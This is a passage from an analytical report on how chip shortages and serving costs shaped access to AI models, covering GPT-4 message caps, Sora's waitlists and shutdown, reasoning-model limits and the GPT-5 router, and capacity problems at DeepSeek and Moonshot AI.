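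Existing subscribers kept their access but could send fewer messages. By November 20, subscribers in threads such as *GPTPlus is now only with 24 GPT4-messages per 3 hours!* were reporting a cap of 40 messages every three hours, down from 50. Custom GPTs stopped responding after about 24 messages. One subscriber pointed out in *ChatGPT Plus and Usage Limits* that OpenAI's help page still listed the limit as 50.

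An OpenAI staff member answered the complaints in the thread *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4, please try again*. They confirmed that the caps had been 40 messages for ordinary GPT-4 chats and 25 for custom GPTs, and that OpenAI had since raised the custom GPT cap to 40. The staff member wrote that the company disliked message caps as much as its users did and that the caps were "mainly a factor of compute scarcity".

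Sign-ups reopened on December 13, after 29 days. Altman thanked customers for their patience "while we found more GPUs", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Plus* (2023). GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that ran GPT-4. ChatGPT also had outages just after the conference, but these are weaker evidence of a shortage because OpenAI blamed them partly on a cyberattack.

The pause came just as GPT-4-level output became cheaper. According to CMSWire, Altman told the conference that GPT-4 Turbo cost developers a third as much as GPT-4 for prompts and half as much for output. The price of a request with 1,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens fell from 6 cents to 2.5 cents. But the new features attracted more users, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, about 16 times the limit of standard GPT-4. Longer prompts would have offset some of the savings.

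### The variable quota

Around April 2024, OpenAI replaced the fixed cap of 40 messages with a quota that changed with demand. The label in ChatGPT read only "Usage limits may apply", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI removes the message limit on ChatGPT's GPT-4*. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces flexible message limit for GPT-4, which not everyone likes* reported that some subscribers had to stop after 10 to 17 messages, while others used the model heavily without reaching a limit.

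This kind of quota wastes less capacity than a fixed cap, because people can send more messages when chips would otherwise be idle. It also made the service harder to rely on, because OpenAI didn't tell subscribers how many messages they had left. Some subscribers blamed the change on OpenAI's decision to let people use ChatGPT without an account, which took effect on April 1. Demand from business customers was another possible cause. More than half a million people had signed up for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to MSPoweruser, and OpenAI had promised them unlimited access.

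### Who could use GPT-4 despite the caps

Before GPT-4 launched, some people were already using it through Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, confirmed on launch day that Bing had been running an early version of the model for five weeks, GeekWire reported. Bing was free, and although it had its own waitlist, Morris (2023), in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*, reported on March 16 that the wait had shrunk to almost nothing.

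Microsoft's limits were also looser than OpenAI's. Bing users could send up to 150 messages a day, according to XDA. A Plus subscriber with 25 messages every three hours could send 75 in a nine-hour working day, so the free product allowed twice as much use for short questions. Bing was less suited to long coding sessions, because Microsoft had adapted the model for search and, according to Thurrott's *(Updated) Microsoft Lets Everyone Try its New Bing Chatbot*, limited each conversation to 15 messages.

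Bing users had held more than half a billion chats by early May, according to TechRepublic's *Bing AI Chat is now open to everyone, though still in preview* (2023). That averages over 5 million a day across three months. Microsoft may have used smaller models for some of these chats, but the figure suggests that GPT-4's scarcity in ChatGPT resulted partly from how Microsoft and OpenAI divided their chips. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft was using the model in Bing's chat, which competed with ChatGPT for users.

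A few organizations also had early access. *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) names the payments company Stripe, the education nonprofit Khan Academy and the language-learning app Duolingo, which planned a subscription tier with two features built on the model. Their customers could benefit from GPT-4 without a Plus subscription or a place on the waitlist. OpenAI's staff had been using it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming.

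Academic researchers had less access, and several described how the limits changed their work. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) tested both models on a training exam for plastic surgeons. Because of ChatGPT's rate limits, the study gave GPT-4 only the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, plus 25 it had got right. GPT-4 answered 22 of those 25 correctly. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023) had to use the chat website because the API still had a waitlist. *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant* (2023) used GPT-3.5 instead, citing the GPT-4 API's "aggressive request rate limits".

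These studies support a modest version of the throttle hypothesis. The limits made it hard to use GPT-4 on thousands of items, but they didn't stop researchers from finding out what it could do. Two of the three teams tested it within months of its release.

### What GPT-4 cost to run

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or the number of chips that served it, so the API price is the best available guide to its serving cost. At launch, OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 prompt tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens. A version that could handle 32,000-token prompts cost twice as much. In October 2023, GPT-4 still cost more than ten times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to *QualiGPT* (2023).

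At 6 cents for a request with 1,000 tokens of prompt and 500 of output, these amounts of use would have cost:

| Messages sent | Monthly cost at API prices |
|---|---|
| 11 a day | about $20 |
| 25 a day | $45 |
| 200 a day (the full cap of 25 every three hours, around the clock) | $360 |

If OpenAI made a profit on the API, its costs were lower than its API prices. But even at half those prices, a subscriber who used the full cap would have cost OpenAI nine times the subscription fee. The cap therefore saved chips and limited OpenAI's losses on its heaviest users. More hardware alone would not have made it profitable to remove the cap at $20 a month.

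From July, people who ran out of messages could pay for more access to GPT-4 through the API if they knew how to use it. These users had faced a firm limit for less than four months, and after that their main obstacle was price.

### How long each group waited

The wait for GPT-4 depended heavily on who wanted it and on which company they got it from:

| Group | Access | Time after launch |
|---|---|---|
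| Early Bing users | February 2023 | 5 weeks before |
| ChatGPT Plus subscribers | March 14, 2023 | none, but with a cap |
| Nearly anyone willing to use Bing | March 16, 2023 | 2 days |
| Existing API customers still on the waitlist | July 6, 2023 | 114 days |
| New API developers | planned by July 31, 2023 | up to 139 days |
| Companies wanting unlimited chat | August 28, 2023 | 167 days |
| Free ChatGPT users | May 13, 2024, through GPT-4o | 426 days |

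Free ChatGPT users waited 14 months for GPT-4's level of ability. At launch, OpenAI had hoped to offer them some GPT-4 queries eventually, but it instead gave them GPT-4o, a newer model that it described as much faster and as having "GPT-4-level intelligence". Anyone willing to use Bing could have had similar ability for free more than a year earlier, so the public did not have to wait for OpenAI to add it to its own free product.

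More chips helped end the sign-up pause. GPT-4 Turbo had been available for about five weeks when Altman announced that OpenAI had found more GPUs, so the cheaper model had not been enough by itself. It is less clear what allowed OpenAI to open the API in July. OpenAI tied further rate-limit increases to its supply of computing power and was retiring older models partly to use that supply better, but the faster 0613 version of GPT-4, also new that summer, may also have helped.

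Cheaper models probably did more to make free access possible than a larger chip supply did. A model that writes much faster usually takes less chip time per answer, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4 behind a subscription even after its chip supply had grown. OpenAI published no figures showing how much each cause contributed. It still limited use of GPT-4o, allowing Plus subscribers up to five times as many messages as free users.

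## Sora and the video waitlists, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into realistic video, in February 2024. It released the model ten months later and had to stop new sign-ups the same day. A much-improved version, Sora 2, followed in September 2025, and OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026. Generating a few seconds of video takes far more computing power than answering a chat message, so Sora always competed with the company's other products for chips.

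### Why video costs so much to generate

Most video generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of several dozen steps, until a clear video remains. The model has to process all the frames together so that objects keep their shape as they move.

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out what this costs for Wan 2.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wan compresses a clip and divides it into tokens, each of which covers a small patch of the picture across about four frames. For a clip of T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide:

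tokens = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

The default clip lasts 5.4 seconds and has 81 frames of 720 by 1,280 pixels, or about 76,500 tokens. The model processes every token 100 times, with two passes at each of 50 denoising steps.

Each pass takes a lot of computation because the model compares every token with every other token. The computation for a long clip therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. Doubling a clip's length nearly quadruples the computation, and doubling both its height and its width increases it up to 16 times. Halving the number of denoising steps only halves the computation.

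Processing requests in batches makes text much cheaper to serve because it uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, but it helps little with video. Delavande and colleagues found that generating a single video already keeps the arithmetic units of an H100 busy, so making two at once would take about twice as long as making one.

They also timed several open models on one H100. The last column of this table assumes that the chip rents for $2 an hour:

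| Model | Clip | Time on one H100 | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 5 seconds, 512 × 704 | 10 seconds | about half a cent |
| CogVideoX-5B | 6 seconds, 480 × 720 | 2 minutes | 7 cents |
| Wan 2.1, small version | 5.4 seconds, 720 × 1,280 | 7 minutes | 23 cents |
| Wan 2.1, large version | 5.4 seconds, 720 × 1,280 | 31 minutes | $1.04 |

The tests did not compare video quality, so the clip that used the least energy may not be a substitute for the one that used the most. They also used public code without every available optimization, and two known techniques might together halve Wan's energy use. Even the small version of Wan used about 90 watt-hours per clip, roughly 2,000 times the average earlier research found for generating text. The gap would be smaller if the comparison were with a reasoning model or an agent.

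Sora's own cost is less certain. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that a 10-second clip takes about 40 minutes of chip time and costs about $1.30, which also works out to about $2 per hour of chip time. A chip that generates 2,000 tokens of text a second, the round figure used earlier for chat, could produce 4.8 million tokens in those 40 minutes.

### Ten months from preview to release

After previewing Sora in February 2024, OpenAI gave access to safety testers, artists and, according to The Washington Times (2024), a select few reviewers and influencers. Everyone else could only watch the sample videos.

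On December 9, OpenAI released Sora Turbo, a faster version of Sora, to paying ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), Plus subscribers could make up to 50 videos a month at 480p, or fewer at 720p. Pro subscribers paid $200 a month instead of $20 and got ten times as much usage. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its Sora video generator generally available* (2024) reported that Plus clips could last up to five seconds and Pro clips up to 20.

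The smaller allowance at 720p makes sense because higher-resolution video takes more compute to generate. A 720p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 480p frame of the same shape. If Sora's compute use grew with resolution as Wan's did, a 720p clip would have needed about five times as much compute as a 480p clip.

These quotas did not keep demand within OpenAI's capacity, and the company stopped creating new Sora accounts on launch day. Altman wrote that OpenAI had "significantly underestimated demand" and would turn sign-ups on and off, Lokmat Times reported. EMARKETER's *Launch of OpenAI's Sora faces traffic struggles, delayed access* reported that new users still could not get in days later. Before the launch, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee had waited a few minutes for a 1080p clip when almost nobody else was using Sora. Digital Trends' *OpenAI finally releases Sora to select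 users* reported that he wondered how long a clip would take once anyone could use it.

A shortage of chips explains the closed sign-ups better than it explains the ten-month wait. OpenAI spent part of that time on safety testing, in which specialists in disinformation and illegal content looked for ways to misuse the model. Sora was also not ready as a product. The February version was much slower, and even the December release often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions. OpenAI wrote that it was still working to make the technology "affordable for everyone". Making the model faster probably both improved the product and let the same chips generate more videos, so it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed to the delay.

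Some restrictions would have applied even with unlimited chips. OpenAI was worried about deepfakes, so it let only a small group of invited testers make videos of real people, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). Sora also would not generate copyrighted characters, but there is little evidence that copyright delayed the release. OpenAI also left the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area out of the release. EMARKETER suggested that complex regulations might keep Sora out of the UK and the EU altogether.

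In spring 2025, demand for ChatGPT's new image generator left Sora short of chips. Because of the surge, OpenAI stopped offering video to new Sora users, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI disables Sora video generation as user surge overwhelms servers*. They could still make images. On April 8, OpenAI announced that new Plus subscribers would wait "on the order of weeks" for video because of capacity constraints. It restored access on April 29, according to its status notice *New users may experience temporary delays in video generation capabilities* (2025).

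### Sora 2's invite codes and daily cap

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with a free iPhone app for making and sharing short videos. At first, people in the United States and Canada could join only by invitation. OpenAI said in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that it used invitations so people would join with their friends, since the app let users put one another into videos.

Capacity was probably a reason too. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its generous free limits were "subject to compute constraints" and that its only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos if demand exceeded the available computing power. The order of admission also depended more on usage and subscription than on friendship. After the first invitations, OpenAI planned to admit heavy users of the original Sora and Pro subscribers first, then Plus and Team customers, according to Tom's Guide's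 *OpenAI just launched Sora 2*.

People reportedly resold invite codes for $10 to $45, although OpenAI banned the practice (Gulf News, *Why OpenAI's Sora invite codes are in high demand*). Resale let some people without an invitation from a friend buy access, but the money went to other users and did not pay for more chips. OpenAI later dropped the invitation requirement in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea for what Tom's Guide's *Sora 2 is now available without an invite* called a limited time.

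In November, OpenAI cut free users to six videos a day. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, gave the reason as "Our GPUs are melting!", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI and Google quietly limit free Sora, Nano Banana Pro*. The new limit still allowed about 180 videos a month, more than three times as many as paying Plus subscribers could make when Sora launched less than a year earlier.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

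On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora. The website and app closed on April 26, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company also abandoned plans to add video generation to ChatGPT.

OpenAI gave computing power as a reason for shutting down the Sora app, telling reporters that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026). Altman later said that "we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*.

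Sora was losing users before it closed, so excess demand does not explain the closure. The number of users had fallen from about a million to 500,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Sacra estimates that monthly downloads fell from 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February. OpenAI was also dealing with copyright disputes and competition from Anthropic in coding tools. It decided that its chips would be worth more running products for programmers and businesses.

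How much capacity this freed depends on Sora's cost, which the Journal reported as about $1 million a day and Sacra as $15 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million a day pays for about 21,000 chips running around the clock, or roughly 4% of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was using to run models in October 2025. By the same calculation, $15 million would pay for about 310,000 chips, or 65% of the total. Sora is unlikely to have used that much while ChatGPT was answering billions of messages a day, so the lower figure is much more plausible.

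If it is right, closing the app freed a modest but useful amount of inference capacity without any wait for new hardware. OpenAI also canceled training runs for new video models, which would have freed more. The decision may not be permanent, because later in 2026 The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a plan to bring the model back.

### What rivals offered

When OpenAI released Sora, people could already generate video with tools that Runway, Luma and the Chinese company Kuaishou had opened to the public in the summer of 2024. In December, Adobe's tools could make clips of up to five seconds and Amazon's up to six, according to EMARKETER, which still judged Sora more capable. But only Pro subscribers could use Sora to make longer clips than these tools allowed, and clips on the Plus plan could be no longer than Adobe's.

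Open-weight models had no quotas or waitlists. Anyone with a suitable chip could run CogVideoX, released in August 2024, and make a six-second clip for a few cents. When Wan 2.1 followed in early 2025, a user with one H100 could make about 46 clips a day with the large version or 210 with the small one. Sora 2 later offered only six free videos a day, but its users needed no hardware. Paying for hardware to avoid a developer's queue makes sense for a studio, but not for someone who wants a single clip.

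Google was under pressure too. In the same week in November 2025 that OpenAI capped free Sora videos, Google cut free users of its image generator Nano Banana Pro to two images a day and withdrew a promise of five daily prompts on Gemini 3 Pro, TechRadar reported. But Google kept developing video models after OpenAI stopped. By March 2026, industry sources were saying that Sora had fallen behind its competitors (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). Closing Sora therefore did little to limit the public's access to realistic AI video.

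### Did the delay help institutions prepare?

The ten months between Sora's preview and its release gave the public notice that realistic synthetic video was coming, and kept the model out of general use during the US presidential election of November 2024. But by then anyone who wanted to make a misleading video could have used another generator, even if the result was less convincing, so delaying Sora gave the public less than ten months of extra time to prepare.

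OpenAI made the clearest preparations in that period, launching Sora with visible watermarks, metadata identifying each file as AI-generated, and an internal tool for tracing videos back to the model. These measures covered only Sora's output, and OpenAI called them imperfect.

OpenAI argued that releasing an early version would give society time to prepare, because people could explore the technology and develop norms for it. Events after the launch of Sora 2 give this argument some support. Copyright holders quickly objected to the use of their characters, and in December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its own. That agreement came almost two years after the first preview, and after the app had reached the top of the App Store. The deal collapsed when Sora closed, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that no money had changed hands.

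Daily limits on the number of videos also do less to prevent deception than a ban on depicting real people. Six attempts a day may be enough to produce a convincing fake, which millions of people can then watch. The limits matter more to an advertiser or filmmaker who needs hundreds of attempts to get a few usable shots.

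## From o1 to GPT-5: caps on reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a model from the same series solved 83% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 13%. But the new models needed far more computation per question, and subscribers at first got about four messages a day with o1-preview. Eleven months later, a Plus subscriber could send 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5's reasoning model. By then, OpenAI had also said that few of its users had been choosing reasoning models.

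### Hidden tokens

According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for API customers, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI charges for them as output. In the guide's example, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens are hidden, so the chips generate about seven times as much text as the customer reads. OpenAI advises customers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

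Suppose a chip produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. In an hour it can write 14,400 answers of 500 tokens each. If the model writes 10,000 hidden tokens before every answer, it can write only about 690. The real number would be lower, because long chains of reasoning also fill the key-value cache. Ord's argument that reasoning would reduce the number of copies depends on this effect.

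On release day, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the models traded off cost and performance for better reasoning and were not a simple step up from GPT-4o.

### The first caps

OpenAI (2024) initially let Plus and Team subscribers send 30 messages a week to o1-preview and 50 to o1-mini. By September 17, five days after the launch, it had raised the limits to 50 a week for o1-preview and 50 a day for o1-mini. The increase was smaller for o1-preview, the larger model, because it cost more to serve, according to Neowin's *OpenAI increases o1 and o1 mini API rate limits for developers*. OpenAI had priced o1-mini 80% below o1-preview.

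Some subscribers disliked the weekly allowance, which was hard to track. One wrote in the forum thread *O1 models' limits increased for Plus and Team users* that they were taking a week off work to use the models and needed to know when their message limit would reset.

The API limits rose much faster. At launch, only customers in OpenAI's highest usage tier could use the models, at 20 requests a minute. Within about a week, OpenAI raised the limit to 500 for o1-preview and 1,000 for o1-mini. New chips can't explain a 25-fold increase in a week. OpenAI had said it would raise the limits after more testing, and the API still lacked basic features, so the original limit was probably largely a precaution with an unfinished product. The increase also required less extra capacity than its size suggests, since few customers were in that tier and not all of them would have used the full allowance.

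The chat caps lasted longer. When o3 replaced o1 in April 2025, OpenAI kept the cap at 50 messages a week, according to users in *Limitations on the OpenAI o-series reasoning models on ChatGPT*. Plus subscribers could send GPT-4o 80 messages every three hours, more than they could send o3 in a week. TechRadar's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT Plus a massive boost* reported that OpenAI later doubled the limits for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Subscribers still couldn't see how many messages they had left.

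### Out of GPUs in early 2025

GPT-4.5, released on February 27, 2025, answered without hidden reasoning but was still expensive to run, because it was OpenAI's largest chat model up to then and each token took more computation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) set out a staged release, with Pro subscribers and paying API customers first, Plus and Team subscribers a week later, and Enterprise and Edu customers the week after that.

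Altman blamed the delay on a chip shortage. He wrote that OpenAI had wanted to give the model to Plus and Pro subscribers together, but "we've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs", VentureBeat reported. He expected tens of thousands more GPUs the following week. All Plus subscribers had access by March 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 delivers on vibes instead of benchmarks* (2025). The shortage clearly caused the wait, and new chips probably ended it after only six days.

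The price was a more lasting obstacle. API customers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. This is what a request with 1,000 tokens of prompt and 500 of output cost on each model:

| Model | Cost per request |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 at its 2023 launch | 6 cents |
| GPT-4o in February 2025 | 0.75 cents |
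| GPT-4.5 | 15 cents |

At GPT-4.5's price, the $20 Plus fee would have covered about four such requests a day.

OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API, because it had to balance serving the model against building new ones. In August, it restricted the model in ChatGPT to Pro subscribers "due to GPUs", according to its release notes. Access to GPT-4.5 shrank over time, unlike access to GPT-4.

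This probably held back little technical work. In OpenAI's own tests, the much cheaper reasoning model o3-mini solved 61% of a set of software-repair tasks and 87% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while GPT-4.5 solved 38% and 37%. GPT-4.5 knew more facts and wrote better, so people who wanted it for writing or conversation lost the most.

A month after GPT-4.5's launch, a popular new image generator in ChatGPT caused the next shortage. OpenAI released it on March 25, and users began making pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Two days later, Altman wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and announced temporary rate limits while OpenAI made the feature more efficient. He said free users would soon get three images a day but did not give the new limit for subscribers (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s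 GPUs*).

OpenAI had planned to include free users from the start but postponed their access because of the surge. On March 31, ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, according to Fortune (2025). By April 1 the tool was open to everyone, and Altman told users to expect delays to releases, which he did not name, and sometimes slow service because of "capacity challenges", as quoted in NE Herald. The surge had also led OpenAI to close Sora's video generation to new users. When a developer runs all its products on one pool of chips, casual use of one product can displace more valuable uses of another.

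### GPT-5 and its router

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and made it the default for every logged-in user, including those on the free plan. Free users had waited 14 months for a model as capable as GPT-4, but OpenAI expected to give all of them GPT-5 within days.

OpenAI could do this partly because most questions never reached the part of the system that used the most compute. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router chose based on the type of conversation, the question's complexity, the need for tools, and what the user had asked for. Writing "think hard about this" in a prompt could trigger the reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on evidence such as which answers people preferred and when they switched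 models by hand, according to the system card quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*.

OpenAI also set caps, which BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* took from the company's support page:

| Plan | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Thinking, selected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 messages every 5 hours | 1 a day |
| Plus | 80 messages every 3 hours | 200 a week |
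| Pro and Team | unlimited | unlimited |

Free and Plus users who reached the GPT-5 limit could continue with GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. Messages that the router automatically sent to GPT-5 Thinking did not count toward the weekly cap.

The router gave OpenAI a way to ration computing power without changing any published limit. Raising the threshold for using the reasoning model would reduce the load on OpenAI's chips, and users would notice only that some answers were worse. The router failed for part of launch day, and GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, Altman wrote in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI then adjusted the threshold and promised to show users which model was answering. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining models dated from around 2018 and that outsiders couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had also used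 routing.

On GPT-5's first day, when it had reached only 20% of paying users, API customers were already using more than 2 billion tokens a minute. That is about 33 million a second, or 11 times the rate Davidson calculated for GPT-4's training chips, although the API total probably includes prompts. 9to5Mac (2025) reported that OpenAI's API traffic roughly doubled in 24 hours and that the release to ChatGPT users took longer than planned.

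### From 200 messages to 3,000

Many Plus subscribers were angry about the cap of 200 reasoning messages a week and about losing older models. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o and, according to The American Bazaar, doubled the standard GPT-5 limit to 160 messages every three hours. On August 12, five days after the launch, it raised the GPT-5 Thinking cap from 200 to 3,000 messages a week and let users who reached the cap continue with a smaller reasoning model. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just got a big new upgrade* confirms both figures. OpenAI warned that it might change the limits again depending on usage.

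The caps on OpenAI's main reasoning model for Plus subscribers had changed as follows:

| Date | Model | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | o1-preview | 30 |
| September 17, 2024 | o1-preview | 50 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 50, later doubled |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 200 |
| August 12, 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 3,000 |

The allowance grew a hundredfold in 11 months, while the world's AI computing capacity was growing a little over threefold a year. Cheaper models probably explain part of the difference. The rest is because most people send far fewer messages than the cap allows. Few subscribers would send 3,000 messages a week, or about 430 a day, so OpenAI could raise the cap 15-fold without needing nearly 15 times as many chips. The old cap of 200 a week, or about 29 a day, had restricted only heavy users.

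OpenAI may also have taken some capacity from other uses. On August 10, Altman wrote that the company would soon explain how it planned "to make capacity tradeoffs over the coming months", LatestLY reported.

Small API customers waited longer for higher limits. In September, OpenAI raised the limit for its lowest paid tier from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000, while the limit for its largest customers stayed at 40 million (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). Before that, a new customer whose requests each used 10,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning, could make only three a minute. GPT-4's default limit in 2023 was slightly higher, at 40,000 tokens a minute, and its requests were usually much shorter.

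### Why so few people had used reasoning models

Altman also said on August 10 that the launch had increased people's use of reasoning models. The share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%, according to the post quoted in Willison (2025).

If the new level fairly measures how many people had a use for reasoning, more than 85% of such people on the free plan and about 70% on Plus had not been using it previously. The true shares could be higher or lower. Altman's figures come from the first days after a heavily publicized launch, when many people were trying the new model. OpenAI also set the router's threshold, so the new level partly reflects how much reasoning the company was willing to provide. The figures count someone who sent one message the same as someone who sent a hundred, so they don't measure how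 much total use grew.

Caps can explain only a small part of the gap. A Plus subscriber with 100 o3 messages a week could have used the model 14 times a day, yet 93% of subscribers used no reasoning model on a typical day. Some heavy users probably ran out early in the week or saved their messages for hard problems, which would have lowered the daily share a little. On the free plan, the share of users who used a reasoning model rose at least sevenfold, even though they could manually select GPT-5 Thinking only once a day. Looser caps can't have caused that increase, so the router is the most likely explanation. The increase among Plus users also came before the cap of 3,000 messages took effect.

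Most people had never switched models. To switch before GPT-5, they had to open a menu and know that o3 was better than GPT-4o at hard questions. Willison read Altman's figures as showing how few had done so, and Fast Company (2025) concluded that many people weren't using AI to its fullest extent.

Later events suggest that many of them didn't want to wait for reasoning either. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped routing questions to the reasoning model for users on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription than Plus, though they could still choose it from a menu. OpenAI said the change would "maximize choice", but a source told Wired that the router had reduced ChatGPT's number of daily users, according to AI News' *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025). Reasoning models could take minutes to answer and cost more to run. The Decoder argued that OpenAI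 should have taught its users why a slower answer can be better.

Waiting time is partly a capacity problem, because running a model faster takes more chip time per token. With cheaper computing power, OpenAI could have offered reasoning by default with shorter waits. Scarcity may therefore have limited casual users more through the default setting than through caps. But from August 12, people who knew they wanted a reasoning model could get more messages than they were likely to need for $20 a month.

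In 2026, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a button that makes it think for longer, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*. When GPT-6 reached ordinary chats that October, Plus, Pro and business customers got GPT-6 Sol, while free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI now limits free users mainly by which model they can use, and much less by how many messages they can send.

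### Models OpenAI did not release

Caps and usage figures cover only the models that a developer offers. On the day GPT-5 launched, Altman wrote that OpenAI "can release much, much smarter models, and we will", but that its main aim with GPT-5 had been to make a useful model that a billion people could afford to use. If so, the cost of serving that many people influenced which model the public got, as well as how often they could use it.

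The post is weak evidence that a chip shortage was holding back a finished model. It came from a chief executive promoting a product, and it did not mention chips, name a model or indicate whether one was ready. A better-documented case is GPT-4.5, a finished model that OpenAI withheld from Plus subscribers that same month for lack of GPUs.

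## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: open weights and overloaded servers

When OpenAI runs short of chips, its customers can't run GPT-5 in another company's data center unless OpenAI allows it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, ran short of capacity soon after releasing popular open-weight models. Other companies were already serving DeepSeek's R1 when DeepSeek's API shortage became acute in February 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much larger than R1, and the company published its weights only after it had stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026.

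### DeepSeek R1 in early 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, with open weights on January 20, 2025. Its app soon passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. In late January, DeepSeek closed registration to new users because of a cyberattack, according to Sankaran (2025), in *Chinese state media blames US for cyberattack that disrupted DeepSeek*. Sign-ups seemed to be working again by February 6. One expert quoted by Landi (2025), in *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns*, thought DeepSeek might have been managing sign-ups "strategically" because of security worries abroad. The closure is therefore poor evidence of a chip shortage.

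The API gives better evidence. DeepSeek's API customers paid in advance, and on February 6 the company stopped letting them add money to their accounts. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) reported that DeepSeek cited a lack of server resources on its website as the reason. Customers could still spend their existing balances, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*.

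Under this kind of launch limit, customers can use only what their remaining balance buys. At the price of DeepSeek's ordinary chat model from February 8, a customer with $100 left could buy about 91 million output tokens and then had to wait. A company that happened to have topped up in January could continue as before, while one whose product was growing quickly might run out in days.

DeepSeek also roughly quadrupled the chat model's output price, to $1.10 per million tokens. Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* reported that this ended a promotional discount, so the shortage may not have caused the increase.

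DeepSeek resumed top-ups in late February after a pause of nearly three weeks. A company representative still warned that capacity would remain tight during the day, according to The Japan Times (2025).

When DeepSeek suspended top-ups, customers could already get R1 from other suppliers. Microsoft had added the model to its Azure cloud about a week earlier, on January 29, and Amazon had added it to its own cloud on January 30. Neither company needed DeepSeek's chips, and R1's license let companies sell access to the model without a deal with DeepSeek.

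Running R1 took a lot of hardware, though. The model's 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has slightly too little. A host needs two such servers, or one with eight H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip-hour, 16 H100s cost $32 an hour. A cloud company can spread that cost over many customers, but few individuals would pay it to avoid a queue.

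### Kimi K3 and the subscription pause

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reported that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models tested. Moonshot's president said the company's annualized revenue had its biggest one-day rise ever on July 17, according to *Kimi K3发布三天后暂停新会员订阅，月之暗面称算力已逼近极限* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

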